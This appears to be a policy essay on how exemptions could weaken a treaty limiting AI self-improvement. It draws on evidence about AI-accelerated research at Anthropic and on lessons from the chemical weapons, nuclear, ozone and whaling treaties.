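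Anthropic also has bills that a limit would not reduce. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, of which the company must pay 70 per cent, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic might withstand a cap on training, since the same data centres could go on serving customers with existing models, but a limit that also froze sales could ruin it. Companies in this position will probably ask for a transitional exemption for capacity they ordered before the treaty, and the drafter should ask what they intend to run on that capacity.

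### Coding is the main product and the main worry

A coding agent that repairs a bank's payment system can also repair the software that trains the agent's successor. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed, so software engineering is the commercial skill closest to automating AI research. An exemption for "software engineering" would allow much of the work that a speed limit on self-improvement is supposed to slow. Without the exemption, the limit would restrict one of the industry's best-selling products.

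Developers probably cannot train one skill into a model without the other, so a workable clause would likely have to depend on who uses the agent and for what. For example, the forty hospitals might use a coding agent to write a program that removes duplicate patient records, while the agent's developer uses it to write a program that removes duplicates from the training text for its next model. The two programs may be nearly identical, but only the second speeds up frontier AI. A clause that exempts customers and restricts developers would separate the two uses, but a developer could get around it by giving its data work to a contractor and selling the contractor a subscription, since the contractor would then count as a customer.

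Developers have a strong reason to look for such arrangements. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A prospectus is stronger evidence than an essay because US law makes a company liable for misleading investors in it, but Mowshowitz is paraphrasing and writes as a critic of the industry's pace. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic will therefore most likely ask for a limit that binds every competitor at once and, like Amodei's November proposal, stops only "full" self-improvement.

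### How much faster AI makes AI research

The best outside evidence on internal use comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

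The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

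These numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much progress a company would lose under a ban on internal use. At 1.9 times the old pace, a company makes 0.9 years of extra progress in a year. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that, the company would lose about 0.7 years of progress, or between eight and nine months, for each year of the ban. The loss would be four weeks at 1.1 times the old pace and a year and a half at 2.9 times. A company that held the only exemption would gain that much on its rivals every year, so on this evidence the exemption could hardly matter or could decide the race.

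Outsiders cannot narrow the range much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The precaution is reasonable, but treaty inspectors would constantly face it, because the facts they need to judge an exemption are the ones a company least wants its rivals to see.

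Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than it speeds up progress. Progress comes from better methods and more training computation, so if computation grows no faster than before, methods must supply the whole increase. Suppose methods normally contribute *s* a year and computation contributes *c*. If the total doubles to 2(*s* + *c*) while *c* stays the same, methods must contribute 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much as before. If methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, that factor is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

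Finding better methods also takes two inputs, researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally, in which case output grows with the square root of the work, and tripling output without extra computation takes nine times the work. The range becomes 4 to 9. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

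The match with the staff's figure is weaker support than it seems. If researchers' work counted for a third instead of a half, the second step would give 8 to 27. People who watch an AI produce huge amounts of code may also overrate its help. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) warned that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function. AI also speeds up some low-stakes coding more than twentyfold, but nobody would have written that code before, and it may be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. Even so, Cotra's distinction matters because companies and the treaty's supporters will argue from different numbers. If the factor of ten is right, a company will say that a ban on internal use would remove nine-tenths of its researchers' effective work, and supporters will reply that its models would still improve at half the present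 pace.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was automating parts of the work with people still involved. But on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

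Both statements may be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and people can remain in charge of that work. But the statements were also made to different audiences. A company that reports acceleration in a safety document may take on extra duties, while reporting it in an interview about faster releases is good publicity. An exemption for "human-led research" would encourage every company to give inspectors the first description.

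Anthropic's safety policy shows how much can depend on such choices. It sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a confidential edition, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If a treaty exemption had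 ended at a factor of two, the company could have kept it for about three more months by treating a figure just under two as short of the limit.

### What the leading companies have agreed to

Within a day of Amodei's September essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with his call to slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to take in embedded evaluators, but he defined the slowdown narrowly. In posts quoted by Huamani and Chan, he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", since safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. Amodei had likewise written that "progress will still seem fast" (Cheng 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). On Altman's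 definition, the slowdown is a by-product of safety work, so a company satisfies it by carrying out the checks, however fast it moves afterwards. A treaty that used this definition would have no quantity to limit.

The document that companies signed later that month contains no slowdown at all. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

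1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open whether Congress or an agency will later turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled.

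The gaps in the companies' commitments are a fair guide to what they want to keep. None of the four layers limits the pace of progress, the size of a training run or the use of AI in research. The first covers biosecurity and chemical threats, but the companies accepted no rule on autonomous weapons or other military uses, which is the gap that Mahmood criticised. They also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in "unintended ways", which leaves room for hacking that a customer or a government has ordered.

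### Do the limits protect the companies that propose them?

Some critics go further than Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who objected to the antitrust waiver, and say the limits are meant to keep the leading companies ahead. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the analyst Zhang Xiaorong accused the leaders of turning "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said this would happen because established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits, while later entrants would struggle to. The newspaper added that Amodei's essay had appeared a day after news of Anthropic's planned share sale, and that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. It also quoted an American critic, Sacks, who had called the proposal "a regulatory capture".

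Liu's mechanism is sound. Suppose that evaluators, audits and tests cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, a figure invented for this example. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $46 billion a year, so it would spend roughly 0.1 per cent of revenue on these requirements, compared with 25 per cent for a rival with annual sales of $200 million.

The timing is weaker evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI shares fell in the week after the essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Neither helps a company that wants to raise money from investors. A limit on the pace of the best models would also restrict the leading companies first. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for the antitrust waiver before acting on safety. None of the companies seems to have answered Gomez's larger point about who would write the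 rules.

The charge is therefore stronger against compulsory audits, which favour large companies, than against a limit on pace, which mostly restrains them. A drafter can reduce the paperwork for small developers, or use public money to pay for their audits, and still apply the limit to everyone who trains a sufficiently powerful model. This would not satisfy a company in Gomez's position if it hopes to reach the frontier, because the limit would stop it from overtaking the companies ahead of it.

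Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so they too have an interest in protecting an exemption for such models. According to the Global Times, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in a spring 2026 count, and nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible US restrictions on them. The exemption would thus have supporters in both China and the US. It would also be among the hardest to withdraw, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

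### Two exemptions that companies fought for

Lobbying is hard to trace because companies talk to many officials, and officials have their own reasons for their decisions. Two cases can be traced fairly clearly.

The European Commission's original draft of the EU's AI Act regulated particular uses and did not deal with general-purpose models. In 2022, as the EU institutions worked out how to add them, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, according to a document that *Time* magazine obtained the following year. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two European start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had also campaigned against strict rules. One of Mistral's advisers was Cédric O, France's digital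 minister until 2022.

The companies got part of what they wanted. The compromise of December 2023 rejected a full exemption and required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Only models with "systemic risk" face the heavier duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over five times the compute of the hospitals' run. Open models below that level are exempt from some of the documentation duties. It is unclear how much of this the companies achieved, because the three governments already wanted European competitors to the American firms. In February 2024, the month the member states approved the text, Mistral released its strongest model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Sympathy for an independent European champion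 of open models had helped Mistral's cause, but the Act did not require it to stay independent or keep releasing open models.

Nvidia designed the H20, introduced in late 2023, for sale to China under a gap in the US export controls. The chip had too little raw computing power to be restricted but enough memory to run finished models well. Washington restricted it in April 2025. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the government had assured it of licences. Officials defended the change with Nvidia's own argument that American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. *Back to the Future* also attributes much of the change to China's hold over rare earths, so Nvidia's persuasion was only one cause. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the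 more powerful H200 as well, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Rhodium Group distinguishes a fixed limit from a "sliding scale", which permits better chips as Chinese manufacturers catch up. Nvidia's argument leads to a sliding scale, and a treaty could end up with one too. If companies may always sell whatever a rival outside the limit already offers, the exemption expands as the technology improves, without anyone voting to expand it.

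### Why a company outbids the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes tend to defeat large groups with small ones. AI exemptions fit his account well. Suppose an exemption is sure to be worth $2 billion a year to one developer, but adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, five times the gain, so the parties should refuse the exemption.

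Spread over a billion people, however, the harm comes to $10 each. For most of them, the time it would take to read the draft clause is worth more than that, and each knows that one more objection will hardly change the outcome. If one person in a hundred gave $1, a tenth of their stake, to a campaign against the clause, it would raise $10 million. The developer could spend $100 million and still keep 95 per cent of its gain.

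The uncertainty also helps the developer. On these figures, the exemption breaks even at a risk of one in 5,000. If the company's experts put the risk at one in 50,000, the expected harm falls to $200 million, a tenth of the exemption's value, and the exemption looks well worth granting. Nobody has the accident records to prove the experts wrong, whereas the $2 billion will appear in audited accounts. The company's owners also cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, their own expected loss at the higher estimate of risk is only half a billion dollars a year, so they will want the exemption even if they believe that estimate.

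Competitors have as much at stake in an exemption as the company asking for it, so a drafter will often learn most about a bad exemption from a rival that did not get it. But the rival may be just as happy with an exemption of its own, which would leave two exemptions instead of one.

### What a limit would cost in growth

Companies can answer that refusing their request would also hurt the public by slowing growth. The best-known estimates of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Economists at Goldman Sachs wrote in 2023 that generative AI could raise yearly growth in US labour productivity by just under 1.5 percentage points for a decade after widespread adoption. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would increase what the economy produces from given labour and capital by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He assumed that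 AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, that companies could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within the decade, and that each automated task would become about 14 per cent cheaper. He multiplied these figures to get 0.66 per cent.

For an American economy of about $30 trillion, a limit that delayed all these gains by one year would cost roughly $450 billion a year on the first estimate and $20 billion on the second, for as long as the economy stayed a year behind. Both estimates are dated. Acemoglu's assumption about how many tasks AI can do profitably looks low now that coding agents bring in billions of dollars in revenue, and Goldman's estimate depends on how quickly businesses adopt the technology and whether displaced workers find other jobs.

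A limit on frontier training would not delay all the gains, however. Both estimates mostly count the benefit of using AI in ordinary businesses, and much of that could continue with existing models. If those models provided half of the gain, the delay would cost half as much. The harm to investment would come sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5 per cent of US GDP in 2027. That figure measures spending, not benefit, and the money and workers could eventually go elsewhere, but a sudden stop could still do a lot of damage.

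Much larger estimates of forgone growth usually assume that AI will automate research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by Charles Jones of Stanford University, weighs such growth against a chance of human extinction and finds that the right choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A negotiator who hears a very large figure from a company should ask whether it assumes self-improving AI. If it does, most of the forgone growth would come from the process the limit is meant to slow, so the danger of that process has to be weighed along with the figure.

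## What earlier treaties show about the forms of exemption

Exemptions in treaties on weapons, chemicals and whales have been tested for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention decides what is exempt by its purpose. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful use as a right, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer licenses exceptions one by one, and the whaling convention lets each government grant exceptions to itself. Doctors, farmers, navies and scientists were among those who wanted these exemptions, and much the same kinds of people will want them for AI.

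### Chemical weapons: a purpose with quantities attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided the types and amounts fit the purpose. Article II permits peaceful purposes (such as industry, farming, research and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. Chlorine is therefore lawful for treating water, but a cylinder of it is a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on a town.

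This breadth has been useful. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, could still treat it as a weapon when they concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped it on Saraqib in 2018. The convention also covered the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury that year, although the parties did not add such agents to the lists until 2019.

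Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters also limited quantities. They sorted the most worrying chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 contains those with almost no civilian use, such as sarin, and a few that doctors need, including a nitrogen mustard that treats some cancers. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may hold these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne in total. Production is mainly confined to a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. Other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare anything or admit inspectors. That amount of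 a nerve agent could still contain many lethal doses, so the drafters accepted some risk to spare universities and hospitals the paperwork.

The parties later made an even smaller exemption for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that laboratories need for diagnostic tests. The treaty requires 30 days' notice before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. The parties dropped this waiting period for medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams of saxitoxin or less, rather than for all medical testing. The sending and receiving governments must still report each shipment by the time it takes place. Because the clause specifies a substance, an amount and a purpose, it leaves very little room to argue about what is exempt.

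For chemicals with more commercial uses, the limits determine who gets inspected. A guide for British companies, UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), gives the inspection threshold as 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year for Schedule 2 chemicals, depending on the chemical, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3. According to *Thresholds*, from India's NACWC, these are generally ten times the amounts at which a company has to file a declaration. Inspectors check the company's figures, look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and check that nobody is diverting material. A state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another state, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. According to the British guide, no state had ever done so, which means the inspection system had been tested only at declared sites.

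The law-enforcement exemption has no such numbers, and it has caused much of the trouble. Each state must declare which riot-control agents it holds, but not how much of each. The convention forbids their use "as a method of warfare", partly because soldiers who are gassed cannot tell tear gas from nerve agent and may retaliate with something worse. Police may therefore use CS, a common tear gas, to control a riot, but soldiers may not use it in battle.

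OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS, a tear gas, in a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian position. OPCW (2025) confirmed more of it along the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region, and a third report followed that June. Laboratory analysis can identify the gas but not who used it, and the third report blamed neither side, as The Sun Malaysia noted. Ukraine has documented over 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions with hazardous chemicals, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. In November 2026, a Ukrainian investigation blamed Russian troops for an attack in 2024. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found that Kyiv's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy said the case rested on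 a fabricated social media post. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports that 34 countries and the EU urged Russia to halt the alleged use.

In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. Over 120 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol. Russia could call this law enforcement, a term the convention does not define.

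The parties took until December 2021 to close this gap. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". These drugs are considered safe under controlled medical conditions but can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol (OPCW, 2021). Switzerland, one of the sponsors, asked for a roll-call vote because many years of discussion had not produced consensus. The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Russia's envoy objected that it did not name the chemicals it covered and that about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere, TASS reported. The first point is fair, but the decision does not restrict those other uses. The decision could pass because the convention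 allows a two-thirds majority to decide when consensus fails. Under the consensus rule of the autonomous weapons talks, any one of the ten opponents could have kept the exemption open.

### Nuclear energy: a right that comes with inspectors

Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further than a purpose test and calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" of all parties. States without nuclear weapons wanted this in return for forgoing them. They must exercise the right without breaking that promise, and Article III requires them to accept safeguards, which are the accounts, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

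The Article IV right is hardest to limit at the enrichment stage, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Enriching natural uranium to the 4 or 5 per cent that most power reactors need takes roughly 70 per cent of the work required to make it weapon-grade. A state can therefore do much of the enrichment needed for a bomb while staying within Article IV.

Iran defended its enrichment programme on these grounds for two decades. The 2015 nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stock of enriched material at 300 kilograms, rather than trying to settle the argument about Iran's intentions. Inspectors could verify both limits, which made a breach obvious but could not keep either government in the deal. The United States left in 2018, and Iran kept within the limits until 2019. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had over 400 kilograms of uranium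 enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level a power reactor can use.

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a less familiar provision, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection altogether for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, which in practice means submarine reactors. The state must promise not to make weapons from the material, tell the agency its quantity and composition, and put it back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use. The agency has to agree to the reporting arrangements, but it has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified details about it.

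No state used this provision for half a century, though Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the 1980s. In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Australia later opened negotiations with the IAEA under its own version of the clause. American and British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium. Outside analysts estimate that each reactor holds several hundred kilograms of it, while the IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could be enough for a bomb.

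Australia has offered conditions that the clause does not require. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and its reactors will arrive as sealed, welded units that never need refuelling. To make a bomb from the fuel, someone would have to cut the reactor open and chemically process the contents, which would be hard to hide.

Diversion by Australia is very unlikely under these conditions. China still objects to the transfer of weapon-grade material to a state without nuclear weapons and wants all IAEA members to have a say. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, worried more about precedent, arguing in 2021 that other states could use the naval exemption as cover for a weapons programme. Brazil, which is also developing a nuclear submarine, enriches its own uranium, so sealed reactors from abroad would offer no protection against diversion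 there. In 2025 South Korea won American backing for nuclear submarines too. The exemption seemed harmless because nobody used it, but it may now have to cover several navies with very different safeguards.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers wanted to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to share any benefits with states that had given up nuclear weapons, at a price that excluded the cost of research. The United States carried out 27 tests for such civilian uses between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union had set off more than 120 such explosions by 1988.

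However, a device that can dig a harbour is a nuclear bomb, and its makers learn much the same things from setting it off as they would from a weapons test. In May 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

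Less than two months after the Indian test, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. If peaceful explosions had been exempt, either side could have tested a larger warhead and called it excavation. Their 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions therefore applied the same limit to each explosion. Engineers could set off several together, up to 1,500 kilotons in total, if the other side could measure each one separately. Observers had the right to attend any group explosion larger than 150 kilotons. Since calling an explosion peaceful no longer allowed it to be larger, there was much less to gain from mislabeling a weapons test.

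The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 removed the distinction by banning "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China had asked for an exemption for peaceful explosions until late in the talks, and settled for a clause under which a future conference may reconsider the matter by consensus. The treaty is still not in force because it lacks several required ratifications, but no state has announced a peaceful explosion since 1988. It helped that these explosions had turned out to be of little use. The American tests, for example, released natural gas that was too radioactive to sell.

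### Ozone: exceptions that shrank every year

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer but allows exceptions for uses where no substitute exists yet. The clearest record concerns methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical" uses. Under the test in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use is critical only if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative. A country also had to show that existing stocks could not meet the need.

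The growers applied to their government, which sent a nomination to a committee of experts. All the parties then decided how much to allow, usually for a single year. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) describes how the committee compared each request with the last approved amount and recommended less when it found a workable alternative. Governments also had to report how much growers used and how much they had left, and to submit a plan for ending the use. Governments submitted over 140 nominations for 2005 and one for 2025.

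| Year | Critical-use exemptions for developed countries (tonnes) | Share of the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 8,082 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 3,235 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 994 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 |
| 2016 | 270 | 235 |
| 2018 | 35 | 0 |
| 2022 | 34 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

Developing countries had until 2015. Their exemptions peaked at 388 tonnes in 2016 and were down to 19 by 2023.

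The exemptions worked less well in the early years than the trend suggests. The rules said to use existing stocks first, yet American companies held about 13,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the whole US exemption for 2005. Some of that gas was probably reserved for other purposes or other countries, and its private owners did not have to sell it to the growers who needed it. Only governments that apply for an exemption have to report their stocks, and the panel suspects that around 1,000 tonnes remain unreported in developing countries.

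Exemptions for methyl bromide shrank mainly because growers found workable alternatives. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, golf courses, tobacco, cocoa beans and pistachios among the American uses that lost critical status as users switched. The last exemption was for strawberry nurseries on Canada's Prince Edward Island, which could not switch because the provincial government barred the main substitute fumigants to protect its groundwater, and growing the plants without soil was expensive to scale up. Canada's exemption stayed at 5.261 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2020. It then fell to the 2.85 tonnes permitted for 2025 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which also records Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026. Canada has since cancelled the use of methyl bromide in soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated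 end-use products?* (2025).

The protocol's exemption for "essential" uses, which mostly covered the gases that propelled asthma medicine out of inhalers, also shrank, though not steadily. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* shows that exemptions fell from 14,281 tonnes in 1996 to 682 in 2009, then rose to 2,488 in 2010, when the ban took full effect in developing countries and their inhaler makers needed exemptions too. The last exemption for these gases was for 2015. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that aircraft crews still rely on halon 1301 to put out fires because nobody has an effective replacement.

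Some uses never needed a licence. The Montreal Protocol's limits exclude methyl bromide that exporters and port authorities use to kill pests in traded goods, and controlled substances that factories turn into other chemicals. In 2024 the first exclusion covered about 8,000 tonnes, roughly 2,000 times the critical-use exemption for developed countries that year, and the second covered some 2.2 million tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). The second figure overstates the damage because conversion destroys most of the substances. But neither group of users has to show each year that it lacks an alternative, and in November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on the factory uses.

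The same document shows that compliance can depend on how a use is classified. Sri Lanka had reported using 34 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2024, weighted by harm to the ozone layer, when its limit was zero. It then confirmed that the gas had been for quarantine and shipping, which reduced its use for treaty purposes to zero. The original report may well have been an honest error, but the correction turned an apparent breach into compliance without changing the amount of gas used.

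### Whaling: governments that license themselves

The 1946 whaling convention contains the loosest exemption of the four treaties. Under Article VIII, a government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit", and the rest of the convention does not apply to these kills. The scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's governing body, reviews the permits but cannot refuse them. The article requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, and they can then sell the meat.

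Governments had less reason to stretch this clause while commercial whaling was legal. In 1982 the commission voted to ban commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987, just as its commercial hunt there ended, and its whalers killed over 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. The next programme, JARPA II, set a yearly target of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

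Australia challenged JARPA II at the International Court of Justice, which ruled on 31 March 2014, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims, and held that Japan's own opinion could not settle the question. They did not define science or try to determine Japanese officials' intentions.

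The court ruled against JARPA II because of the details of the programme. Japan had barely considered whether it could kill fewer whales or use methods that killed none. The catches also bore little relation to the plan. Whalers took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and over seven seasons they took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan kept the same research aims throughout. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales. The court did not object to the sale of meat as such.

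Japan obeyed the order and ended JARPA II. It then filed a declaration excluding disputes over marine life from the court's jurisdiction, and in 2015 it started another Antarctic programme, with a catch of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment narrowed the exemption for a while, but it came nine years after JARPA II began, and Article VIII still lets each government issue its own permits.

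### What kept exemptions narrow, and whether software allows it

Limits on quantities that inspectors could check did more to keep these exemptions narrow than any description of a purpose. Training computation is a similar quantity for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes to prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. These tiers resemble the ones for Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors would count AI chips, which are specialised and expensive, and frontier work requires thousands of them.

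The comparison weakens with time. A gram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, better methods and data make models trained with the same computation more capable. If methods became three times as efficient every year, an illustrative rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. An exemption for runs below a fixed size would therefore cover more capable models over time, and the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold.

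It also mattered who decided whether to grant an exemption. Growers who wanted to keep using methyl bromide had to convince experts and then other governments, whereas Japan set its own quota for whales. Requiring outside approval would carry over to AI fairly easily, since it concerns institutions and not the technology. But a committee can discuss strawberry pests openly, whereas one that judged frontier training runs would need the kind of detail that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. It would probably have to meet in private, and other governments would have to trust its findings.

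Evidence from outside an exempt project is scarcer for AI than for chemicals. Chemists can test soil from a trench, and measurements of the atmosphere provide a check on the Montreal Protocol. Estimates of emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, are 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes lower than those measurements imply, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The parties therefore know that their figures are wrong, though not where the extra gas comes from. A large data centre can be detected through its power use and chip purchases, but nothing outside the building reveals whether it is training a model for medical use or for hacking.

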